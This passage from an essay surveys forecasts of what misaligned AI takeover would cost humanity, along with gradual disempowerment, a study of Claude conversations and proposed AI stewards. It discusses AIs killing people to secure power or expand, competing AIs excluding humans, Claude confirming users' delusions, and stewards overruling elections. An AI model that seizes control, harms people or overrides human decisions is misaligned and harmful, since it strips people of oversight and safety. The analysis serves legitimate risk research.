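or about 70%. He also sees a 30% chance of strong concern, by which he means that the AI would give more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping people alive. Strong concern would overcome most of the obstacles that defeat a slight one, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, and the product rises to about 72%. It rises a little further because some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all. This leaves about a 25% chance that expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity, which includes a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

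He then estimates that about 30% of people would die from expansion, averaged over all possible outcomes. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points. Outcomes in which a large fraction die but some survive contribute about 7 more, and outcomes with fewer deaths contribute another 7.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Greenblatt's other figure |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
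| The AI wants people dead, or wants to change them in ways as bad as death | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects an average of 35% of people to die. He doesn't show how he reached 35%, but the other figures give about the same result if the dangers are independent. The expected share of people who die is then

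0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

or about half.

All these numbers are personal judgements. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and his views have changed a lot. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* he first gave a 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people. He lowered this to a third after a reader questioned it, and to 20% in a later edit.

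The result also depends heavily on the first number. Without payment from elsewhere, only Greenblatt's 50% for kindness would remain, and the chance that slight concern exists and is enough would fall from about 70% to 40%. The reader who doubted that aliens would pay for humans put the chance of any slight concern at no more than 10% to 15%. On that view, expansion would probably kill nearly everyone, even if Greenblatt were right about everything else.

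John Clark Levin admires Greenblatt's work but arrives at about 89% expected deaths after a takeover. Levin expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination, for four reasons:

- People would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil. Either they would stop the AI early, or it would exterminate them to end the threat.
- Societies hold off disaster until their defences fail, and then collapse. In a pandemic, deaths can rise more than tenfold once hospitals are overwhelmed and drug factories shut.
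- A superintelligence strong enough to kill half of humanity would probably be strong enough to kill everyone many times over. Levin compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few fall in between.
- AI may not calculate costs calmly. When today's systems defy people, he says, they have often slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, and a superintelligence might do the same.

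The comparison with airliners is loose, since plagues and wars have often killed a large part of a population and spared the rest. It also only partly applies to Greenblatt's 50% estimate, which is an average that includes a 25% chance of extinction, not a prediction that half of humanity would die in any particular case.

Levin and Greenblatt differ more deeply on the likelihood of a nearly bloodless takeover. Greenblatt gives it real weight, while Levin's arithmetic suggests he considers it too unlikely to matter. Without assuming a takeover, Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of only a tiny remnant surviving in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of humanity dies, and a 63% chance of fewer deaths. These figures yield an expected death toll of 89% of humanity given a takeover, assuming that half of humanity dies in the 8% case and that no takeover happens in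 the 63% case.

### Impatience, races and the fight for power

Delay seems a small loss only to a patient AI. If an AI cared much more about this year than about the distant future, waiting a month might lose it more than a millionth of everything it valued, and slight concern for people might not be enough to make it wait. Greenblatt replies that most kinds of impatience would make a takeover less likely, because gains that came later might be worth much less to the AI, and it would have more reason to accept an early deal with humans.

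Christiano fears competition between AIs more than their indifference to people. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month. If both stop for a month to move people into shelters, each keeps half of the total. If only one stops, its share falls to a third. AIs that each cared slightly about people would therefore want an agreement to stop together, and Greenblatt expects the danger only if they could not coordinate. Coordination alone would not protect people, because rivals could agree to divide the Earth between them and leave humans out of the agreement.

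An AI might also kill people to gain power. Christiano and Greenblatt both think this is more likely if the AI is weak, since a weak AI would find it harder to keep people from being a threat. It might release an engineered virus, or start a nuclear war with faked orders once it had enough robots to rebuild. Failed attempts could also kill many people, and a larger number of rogue AIs would make it more likely that one of them had something to gain from mass death.

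Greenblatt finds it reassuring that human coups usually kill only a small part of the population. Critics answer that coup leaders want a country to rule, whereas an AI with robots could do without subjects. His better argument is that an AI slowly gaining control has good reason to avoid killings that would unite people against it, and may gain nothing from them once it has won. He also guesses that even a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

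The argument that keeping people alive would take few of an AI's resources applies fully only once the AI is secure in its power. The first AI able to attempt a takeover might be barely strong enough to succeed, and a living population could be a serious risk to it.

### Concern for something other than us

An AI that cared slightly about humans might not care about the humans who exist. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he expects it to build an improved copy of what it liked and discard the original. He says people who set out to preserve nature might likewise end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffered. An AI that had learned to enjoy human approval might fill a computer with crude simulated people who constantly praised it.

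Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes asking others what they want. If people tried to help a weaker species and its members hated the plan, most would try something else, and they would not need a complete theory of what was good for that species. Soares worries that asking would not be enough, because people's wishes are inconsistent and they might agree to every step of a process whose outcome they would have rejected at the start. The debate moved him slightly toward thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them rather than simply kill them.

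A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that AI might pick up a different value from human culture, respect for the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, and it would have no reason to replace existing humans with better versions. It would leave them alone, as it would any other creature in their place.

Greenblatt's definition of death includes greatly changing people without their informed consent. Anyone who shares Soares's worry should therefore put the chance of extinction from AIs that want to harm or alter people higher than Greenblatt's 4%.

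### Why slight concern might buy nothing at all

Critics of Greenblatt argue that an AI could slightly prefer people alive and still devote none of its resources to them, since it could always get more of what it values by using those resources elsewhere. They compare the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of her money on apples.

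The size of the cosmos makes this worse. A year's delay forfeits less than a tenth of a billionth of the endowment, but on the same figures that is about 30 billion stars, or a third of a galaxy. One of Greenblatt's readers described an AI that loses 1 point of value for each person it kills, gains 1,000 from a star it uses itself and gains 10 from a star it gives to humans. The reader offered this as an AI that would keep people alive and never give them anything more. For this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. But if sparing them delayed it by even a month, it would lose nearly three billion stars at the rate above, so it would kill everyone. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that an AI with a strong wish to spare people could still kill them if it weighs that wish against everything it could build.

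Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, like that of people who would give a small part of their money to a cause however rich they turned out to be. Most people, including many who like to maximise the good, would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy. He agrees that an AI that judged the universe only by how its matter ended up would not spare humans. His 85% estimate covers only motives strong enough for an AI to accept what it would actually have to give up to spare them.

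This answer is coherent, but it requires much more of the AI than the word "slight" suggests. The AI has to set aside a share of its wealth for people and keep doing so after it learns how much that share could buy. Humans often behave like this. Whether an AI would depends on how training shapes its motives, which we can't infer from the fact that keeping people alive would take few resources.

### Life on a minute share

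If an AI's concern for people is of the right kind, they could be safe and still remain powerless forever. Keeping humans alive might take less than a ten-billionth of an AI's resources, while giving them even 1% of the cosmic endowment would take more than a hundred million times as much. An AI could easily care enough to keep people alive but not nearly enough to give them that share. In 2025, one proponent of this forecast put the chance of extinction at about 20%, the chance that humanity would get a significant part of the endowment at 2%, and the chance of a future badly at odds with what people want at 1%, with nearly all of the remaining 77% going to permanent disempowerment.

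Critics call this outcome fragile, arguing that AIs that valued people slightly less would let them die, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power with them. A fair reply is that an AI would give up far less by keeping people alive than by sharing power, so a wide range of concern for people could lead to this outcome. That doesn't show how likely an AI's concern is to fall within that range.

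Humans kept alive without power might live comfortably. Farmers confine animals in bad conditions because it makes meat cheaper, and conquerors have mistreated people to profit from their work. A superintelligence with mature technology would have no use for human bodies or labour, so it would have no such reason to make people suffer. Once it had decided to keep them, running their world well would take only a small part of the resources it had set aside for them. It could cure their diseases, prevent wars and perhaps let them live as long as they liked.

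In the poorest outcomes, people might live in shelters on a dead planet or as uploads on a few racks of computers. In richer ones, they might have the Earth or even a star of their own. Greenblatt thinks a patient AI could give humanity a star within a few decades and lose almost nothing, because one star out of so many matters far less than the delay at the start.

People could not become as capable as the leading AIs, because they would need matter and energy to think with, and the AIs would already own nearly all of it. The AIs would also stop people from building a rival superintelligence. People living as uploads might have no direct way to act on the physical world. In the very distant future, when the stars have burned out and energy runs short, people's tiny, fixed share of resources would also limit how long they could last. People would have no means of changing this situation,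 and whether it would be a terrible loss for those who were otherwise content is a question about values.

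## The view that people would lose influence gradually, without a takeover

People could also lose their influence by handing AI one task after another, each time for a sensible reason, without any AI seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that the loss could become effectively irreversible even if AI improved only in small steps.

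On this view, institutions serve people partly because voters can remove a government and customers can stop buying a product. Governments and companies also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and cooperate, which protects people even when they are not voting or shopping. A ruler who starved his workers would soon have no revenue and no army. This protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. AI that did all the same work better and more cheaply would remove it. It would also weaken votes and boycotts, which work partly because people can refuse to cooperate.

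David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, summed this up in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

This process could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and none conspired with another. Competition creates the pressure, because firms like the one Dean Ball imagines would beat rivals that kept people involved.

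### The economy

Duvenaud expects that if AI were better at every job, employers would avoid using human workers even where comparative advantage might leave them some work, because involving slow and unreliable humans in fast automated production would seem irresponsible. Investors would also stop paying for universities and training once more automation earned a higher return, which would make the next generation of workers even less competitive.

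An example with invented figures shows how this could affect a government. Suppose a country has a national income of 100. Workers earn 60 in wages, and the owners of capital (land, machines, software and so on) receive 40. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%. AI then reduces wages' share of national income from 60% to 5%, while the economy either stays the same size or triples.

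| | Before | After, with no growth | After, with income tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| Capital income | 40 | 95 | 285 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Tax on capital | 8 | 19 | 57 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 20.5 | 61.5 |
| Wage tax as a share of revenue | 69% | 7% | 7% |

If workers' share of income falls from 60% to 5%, their total wages fall by 92% without growth and by 75% if the economy triples. The economy would have to grow twelvefold for workers to earn as much as before.

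The government can cope with the change in revenue fairly easily. Without growth, it could replace the lost revenue by raising the tax on capital from 20% to about 26%. If the economy triples, it could compensate workers in full without raising any rate. Their wages after tax would have fallen from 42 to 10.5, so compensation would take 31.5. With its old spending of 26, the government would need 57.5 in total, and it would collect 61.5.

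The workers would then be as well off as before, but three-quarters of their income would come from a government that got only 7% of its revenue from taxing their work. A general strike, which used to threaten at least 69% of the government's revenue (and more if the machines stopped too), would threaten only that 7% if the machines could run without the workers. If a later government cut the payments, the workers would have very little to bargain with.

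### The state

Duvenaud thinks liberal democracy spread because it made countries stronger, not because rulers became more enlightened. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. If AI did the work and the fighting, a government would no longer gain these advantages from treating its citizens well, and supporting them would become an expense.

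Oil-rich countries offer mixed evidence. Saudi Arabia levies no income tax on its citizens' wages and has no elected national parliament. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can evidently survive a change in the source of a state's revenue. But both countries still need soldiers, officials and engineers, so neither shows what would happen if a state needed almost nobody's work.

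In Duvenaud's account, politicians increasingly pass on what their AI advisers tell them. At first this may make governments work better, and voters may feel better represented. Candidates would promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge of important decisions. But a government that kept those promises would fall behind its rivals, so voters would keep electing people who could not keep them.

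Duvenaud also expects governments to restrict civil liberties. States can tolerate disruptive protests today partly because most people have jobs to go to. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing but free time, he thinks a state that let them all protest as effectively as people can today would collapse. Citizens might also want to silence each other, because if everyone lived on payments from a fixed budget, one group could get more only if another got less. He admits that people might instead campaign together for a larger budget.

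Wiblin saw a tension in this account, since people with more free time and help from AI should be more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that this power would be the reason for the crackdown. If so, this part of the process would hardly be gradual, because people would notice a government taking away their right to protest and might resist while they still could.

People can keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. English kings once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money, but today's king has neither power. Defenders of the gradual view think elected politicians, and perhaps voters, could end up in a similar position, with AI acting in their name.

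Critics reply that kings lost power through force or the fear of it. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne after defying Parliament, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later monarchs gave up their remaining power more peacefully because they knew what had happened to those who refused. On this reading, the comparable future is that AI violently takes over some countries and the others then surrender.

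### Culture

Until now, ideas could spread only through people, so an idea that ruined everyone who believed it tended to die out with them. AI systems can also write stories, make arguments and keep people company, and they may communicate more and more with each other. Ideas could then spread because they suited machines or held people's attention, whether or not they benefited anyone.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic critique, argues that people would probably keep their influence over culture if they stayed much richer than AI, because producers would have to offer them what they wanted. Defenders of the gradual view answer that culture shapes what people want, and can do so without much funding. They point to anonymous social media accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with little money, that influence right-wing debate in the United States.

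Humans would probably still own the AI systems that produced most culture, but this might do little to preserve human influence over it. The owners of a clickbait company, for example, want it to make money and may not approve of what it publishes.

Limited attention gives people some protection. The French court read Voltaire, who mocked it, partly because none of its flatterers were as witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, readers will no longer have to choose between good writing and writing that supports their interests. People who wanted to defend human interests might need to fund only 1% of the AI systems producing culture, because even a small effort could make their material about as engaging as everyone else's. This would work only if people preferred such material when they saw it.

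### How one loss leads to another

Companies that have replaced their workers with AI have a reason to lobby for more automation, and their profits can fund the lobbying. A government that depends on those companies for tax revenue has less reason to restrain them. Voters who are used to relying on AI may not want the companies restrained either. One of the paper's authors worries most about a popular movement to hand over as much power to AI as possible, as quickly as possible.

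But if the economy, culture and the state affect each other, and all three serve people reasonably well today, why wouldn't they help to keep each other that way? A small model makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose AI directly takes 10 points of human influence, out of 100, from each domain. For every point that people lose on average in the other two domains, they lose another *k* points in this one. The total loss *x* in each domain is then

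*x* = 10 + *kx*, so *x* = 10 / (1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.5, people lose 20 points in each domain, and if it is 0.9 they lose all 100. But people who lose their wages might vote for higher taxes on AI, or refuse to buy from companies that have sacked their staff. In that case *k* is negative, and at −0.5 the loss is less than 7 points. Kulveit and colleagues think losses will reinforce each other, while their critics expect people to use their remaining influence to recover what they have lost. Nobody has measured *k*, and it could be negative while people can still strike and vote effectively, then turn positive later.

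### Whether people would keep what they own

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages would end, but argues that some people would still own capital and earn a large income from it. They would not need to understand the new economy, because AI could invest for them, just as venture capitalists invest other people's money today. In the example above, the owners receive 285 when the economy triples.

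Most people own little capital, however, and may not be able to buy much of what becomes valuable. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Duvenaud compares future owners to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections. The new industries made the country much richer, but by his account the aristocrats mostly missed out and ended up slightly poorer.

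This comparison shows how a powerful class can lose its position without anyone taking its property. But the people who replaced that class during the Industrial Revolution were also human. Laws that stop most of the public from investing in AI companies would also stop AI systems from investing, so the immediate result might just be a smaller group of rich humans.

Duvenaud asks whether property rights would last if the owners contributed nothing. A few people might own an economy hundreds or thousands of times as big as today's without producing anything or deciding how it ran. Their ownership would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Critics answer that property already depends entirely on the state. Defenders of the argument reply that people will have more to lose. Workers who lose their savings today can live on their wages, but people without jobs may have nothing to fall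 back on, like a pensioner who loses his pension.

Guive Assadi, in episode 48 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), suggests giving AI systems property rights. They would then depend on the same legal system as humans, and would not want to undermine it by stealing from people. If newer models kept making older ones obsolete, AI systems might also worry that a law allowing everything to be taken from those who are no longer useful would later be applied to them.

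This gives AI systems a reason to protect human property even if they don't care about humans. But the law can protect one group's property and not another's, as it did when Europeans took Native Americans' land. AI systems might agree on a rule that denied this protection only to humans. They would find it harder to agree if they differed greatly from each other and some were already falling behind. Assadi's proposal would also let AI systems accumulate wealth and political influence legally, which could speed up the process that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

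Even secure property might not be enough to protect people. Duvenaud expects the early years to be comfortable, with cheap goods and good services, possibly for a long time. The danger comes when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce. Suppose a household spends 10% of its income on land and energy. If its income grows by 2% a year and the prices of both grow by 5%, then after about 80 years they will take all of its income, and the household will be unable to afford somewhere to live even though its income is almost five times as high.

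People who could still pay might face moral pressure instead. Duvenaud imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land, using energy that could support millions of virtual beings. Other members of that society might think those beings deserve the energy more and consider the family criminally selfish.

Duvenaud doesn't claim this is certain. Keeping humans alive would take very few resources, and he finds it plausible that they would go on receiving a small share of the wealth forever. He says he has no "slam-dunk story" for how they would lose it. He has good reasons to think that owners who contribute nothing would be vulnerable, but those owners might still keep what they have.

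### Whether aligned AI would protect people's influence

AI systems that did what people wanted could warn them that they were losing influence and advise them what to do. Presidents, ministers and company directors would have the strongest reasons to listen, since they have the most power to lose. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore argues that it is hard to see how the people at the top could lose power without misalignment. It concludes that the convincing versions of the gradual story involve either misaligned AI or power concentrated among a few humans.

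Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues reply that calling an AI "aligned" doesn't specify whom it serves. If a government's AI serves the government as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever it recommends, with no human holding real power. If it serves the president personally, the country could become a dictatorship, although citizens and officials would probably fight that.

Critics ask why officials would not foresee this and change the AI's instructions, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's stated purposes, which include protecting its people. The answer depends on how clear those purposes are. An AI told to protect citizens might protect their lives and incomes and still leave them with no say.

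Leaders might also see the danger and accept it. A ruler could agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let AI do as it pleased with his domain. If enough rivals made that bargain, he might have to make it too to keep up. The rivals could all agree to stop, but they would first have to settle how to divide the gains from stopping, and there may be no division that all of them consider fair.

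Chin and colleagues define staying in control as requiring people to notice what is happening, decide what to do about it and act effectively. A good AI adviser would be very useful for noticing and deciding. But if employers no longer need workers and the government can ignore a strike, even perfect advice may not give people an effective way to act. The advice would help most if people received it early and took it seriously.

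### What the process needs

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues requires AI to keep improving until it can replace people in nearly all the work that institutions depend on, though it doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. If progress stopped before then, people would keep some of their bargaining power.

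People might keep a lot of their influence even if labour earned only a small share of national income. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny fraction of national income, but they can stop every flight in a country. If the 5% of income that still went to labour in the example paid for work that AI could not do, a strike would threaten far more than 7% of the government's revenue. However, very few people might hold that power, and they might use it only for their own benefit.

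Another assumption is that institutions serve people fairly well now. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American policy with public opinion on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002, and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Some critics infer that AI would only continue an old trend. "Gradual Disempowerment" answers that its argument does not require today's institutions to be just or fully responsive, only that they serve people better than they would if they did not depend on people.

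Governments could also interrupt the process deliberately. The paper suggests a progressive tax on revenue from AI, laws that require human oversight of key decisions, and AI delegates that could represent people's interests as quickly as other AI systems act. Critics doubt that oversight would be effective if the overseers could not understand the decisions and would lose their jobs for slowing them down. A country that imposed such rules alone would also be at a disadvantage. The paper concedes that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

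Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. This estimate covers other paths as well as the gradual one. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually lose some of their influence until an alignment failure or a much faster takeover interrupts the process.

### Seizure of power by a few people

Gradual disempowerment differs from a small group of humans using AI to seize power. Such a group would have leaders and a plan, might act within days, and would keep the influence that everyone else lost. Gradual disempowerment needs no plan, and even the people who run governments and companies could eventually lose their influence. The two are still connected, because coups have usually needed soldiers and officials who were willing to obey. AI that replaced those people would remove an obstacle to a coup as well as a reason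 to treat citizens well. Making sure that no single person could command a country's military AI might prevent a coup, but it would not stop companies from replacing their workers.

### Evidence from current use

The best available data on people deferring to AI come from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

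The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own or her actions go against her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard of agreement when there are only four levels.

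Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In typical cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that spies or relatives were conspiring against him, or that he was a prophet. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. Evidence that beliefs had actually been distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and evidence of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and regretted it at once. The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

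The problem was concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of harm. For software development, which made up about 40% of all use, the figure was less than 1%.

These rates are low, but very many people use chatbots. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day. Such cases fit Chin and colleagues' claim that AI far below superintelligence can already make people lose some control over their lives.

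They are only weak evidence of a lasting loss of influence over society. Someone who ends a relationship on Claude's advice does not lose a job or a vote by doing so. The study's definition also leaves out much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. It would not count a person as disempowered if she held accurate beliefs and acted on her own values under a government that ignored her. Nor does it count the loss of a skill unless people need that skill to judge or act for themselves, even if the loss makes a whole society dependent on AI.

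Users' ratings are more relevant to the gradual argument. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that trains its AI to please customers could therefore encourage them to defer to the AI without intending to and without losing business. The share of such conversations among those that users chose to rate also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

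Sharma and colleagues suggest that this might eventually affect institutions through competition. Before AI systems compete with people on their own, people working with AI will compete with people working without it. If those working with AI produce better work that reflects human values less faithfully, they could still win, and more of the economy and culture would gradually move away from what people want.

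Figures on jobs and on companies' use of AI concern an earlier step in the argument, that employers will need people less. If young people had more trouble finding work in the occupations where AI is most capable, that would be evidence for this step, but it would not show that people as a whole were losing influence. People might find other work, and they could still vote for a government that taxed AI or restricted its use. A rise in the number of companies using AI would show even less, since a company can use it every day and employ as many people as before. Stronger evidence would be a fall in labour's share of national income across many countries, followed by repeated failures of voters to get policies that most of them wanted and had previously been able to get.

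## The view that a superintelligence could look after humanity well

Gradual disempowerment would be accidental, but some people would deliberately hand much of humanity's influence to an AI steward because they think a wise enough AI would govern better than people do.

A superintelligent steward could search for cures day and night, and it could prevent wars by ensuring that no attack would succeed. It would have no elections to win or relatives to enrich. Human governments compare badly. They organised the Holocaust, and in 1983 the world depended on one Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, to judge correctly that a warning of American missiles was false.

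A steward might also protect people from other new technology. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that nobody can realistically halt technological progress, which lets small groups do more and more damage with less money and skill. He gives the example of a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists. He expects governments to find it harder and harder to spot such people in time, and he considers a permanent ban on new technology undesirable. He therefore thinks humanity should probably build an AI that keeps order for a limited period. Goertzel says he hates bosses and bureaucracies but accepts government because armed gangs would rule without it, and he accepts an AI nanny for the same reason.

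Part of this argument doesn't depend on any AI escaping control. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligence is that it would give people great power and make it easy for them to create dangerous technologies. If he is right, people would still need protection from the owners of perfectly obedient AI systems, though that protection would not have to come from an AI that rules.

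Critics reply that humans would first have to design a benevolent superintelligence, and people too foolish to govern themselves may also be too foolish to design their ruler. Supporters can answer that careful people would have to get the design right only once, whereas governments have to make good decisions every day. But if the designers got it wrong, people might not be able to remove the superintelligence the way voters can repeal a bad law.

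### Four designs and one vote

The main proposals differ in how much an AI would decide and whose wishes would guide it. To see the differences, suppose a new injection cures a hereditary heart disease that kills 1,000 of a city's million residents every year. The city votes 60% to 40% to ban the injection. Most of those who voted for the ban wrongly believe that the injection causes infertility.

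The most ambitious design is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in a paper of the same name. A superintelligence would begin by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example of volition, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition is to have box B, even though he decided to take box A. The AI would predict what people would want if they had better information, more time to think and a better character by their own standards, and how they would influence each other as they grew wiser together.

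These predictions could fail in several ways, and Yudkowsky has a name for each:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are.
- *Muddle* is how far they contradict each other. Someone who would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't has muddled wishes about bananas.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred would agree about box B as soon as he looked inside, so the distance is short.

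The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, which is different from a majority vote. Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, that would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all cheesecake, but not to fill people's lives with it now.

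In the city, most supporters of the ban would change their minds if they knew that the injection was safe for fertility, so their volition is to allow it. But suppose 10% of voters object on religious grounds and would still object if they knew everything. If they only want to refuse the injection themselves, the AI can satisfy everyone. If they want nobody to have it, their objection is clear and strong, so it counts for more than their share of the vote. The preference for preventing things doesn't decide the case, because lifting the ban would both prevent deaths and impose a policy. Yudkowsky gives no formula for the weights.

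While finishing the essay, he decided that rules of this kind might belong in the society that the AI eventually produced, rather than in the first version of the AI. The first version has to determine what system humanity would want, which might be a constitution, another AI or no AI at all. If people chose to go on living under their extrapolated volition, he would have it set a few background conditions of life, comparable to laws of nature and simple enough for everyone to learn, and leave individual lives alone. As an example of an existing condition he would change, he gives the fact that people age, weaken and die. Such an AI might therefore eliminate the heart disease without overturning the city's vote, which would no longer apply to anything.

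Goertzel's nanny would be much less intelligent, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would run a worldwide surveillance system and a huge number of robots. Its makers would instruct it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, to stop technologies that would interfere with its job, and to hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. In the city, the instruction to abolish disease favours the injection. The inhibition depends on a majority of all humans, and the 600,000 people who voted for the ban are less than 0.01% of humanity. The nanny would probably supply the injection unless most people in the world objected to an AI overruling an election.

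In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom sorts AIs by how much they act on their own. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post about the book, quotes its definition of a sovereign as an AI with "an open-ended mandate to operate in the world". *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the book's chapter on these types, notes that an AI with an ordinary office job could also be a sovereign. The definition covers an AI's freedom to act but not its values, so it doesn't settle what a sovereign would do about the ban. A sovereign whose goal was to save as many years of life as possible would overrule the city, but one whose goal included respect for elections would not. An AI that acted on humanity's extrapolated volition would be one kind of sovereign.

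The most modest design is an AI that only prevents catastrophes. Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, describes one in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). It is named after the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by Robert Nozick, in which the government does little beyond protecting people from violence and theft. Neyman's AI would stop invasions, genocides, large bioterrorist attacks and the construction of rival superintelligences. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the attack would fail, and if Russia persisted, it would destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. It would leave individual murders to the police. It also wouldn't interfere with the city's ban, even though 50,000 residents might die of the disease over the next half-century.

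| Design | What decides the matter | Likely response to the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What people would want with better knowledge and more thought | Allow the injection, or remove the disease without touching the vote |
| Nanny | Its fixed instructions, unless a strong majority of humans would object | Supply the injection |
| Sovereign | Whatever goal its makers gave it | Unknown until someone specifies the goal |
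| Night watchman | Whether the ban threatens a catastrophe | Do nothing |

A steward that could overrule the vote would save many lives here because the voters were wrong about a fact. It could also overrule the voters when they were right and it was wrong.

### Whose values would count

Yudkowsky thinks that giving an AI steward a short list of moral principles would be a disaster even if the AI followed the list faithfully. Humans have hundreds of drives, and an AI that served ten of them would disregard the rest whenever they conflicted with those ten. He cites the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and danger without regard for their liberty.

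He proposes extrapolating everyone's wishes to keep the programmers from imposing their own. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers capable and cautious enough to build a superintelligence, and asks what advice he would give them. Neither side could usefully tell the other to adopt its values, but both could accept advice to include the whole world and to look for what people would want after learning more. They could agree on this because nobody knows the result yet, and the terrorists might even expect a better-informed humanity to convert to Islam.

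The method still needs a definition of "everyone". Yudkowsky would start with the people alive when the AI begins, and include others, such as chimpanzees, if those people's extrapolated wishes favoured it. He considered giving each individual his own wish instead, but he thinks the programmers would then have to permanently fix the rules for how individuals affect each other. A collective process could later switch to an individual one, but he doesn't think the reverse would be possible. He admits that the programmers would have a huge influence on the future whatever they chose.

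People's wishes may also conflict even after extrapolation. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable, but some conflicts need settling, and the method of settling them can go badly wrong. One proposal lets different views bargain with each other, on the understanding that if they can't agree, a lottery will make one person dictator. Suppose 1% of people would use that power to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good world is good. If a good world is worth 1 and an empty one 0, the lottery is worth

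(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01

to everybody else. They would therefore rather accept a bargain that gave them nothing than risk the lottery, and the 1% could demand nearly everything in return for not creating hell. A different fallback would avoid this result, but someone has to notice the flaw before a superintelligence applies the rule.

A simpler objection is that the AI needn't extrapolate. To learn what people will think in a thousand years, it can wait and ask them then. This would be more reliable, and it suits decisions that can wait, but it doesn't help with a war or a rival AI next week, or with the residents who will die of heart disease before opinion in the city changes.

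### How weaker minds could check a steward

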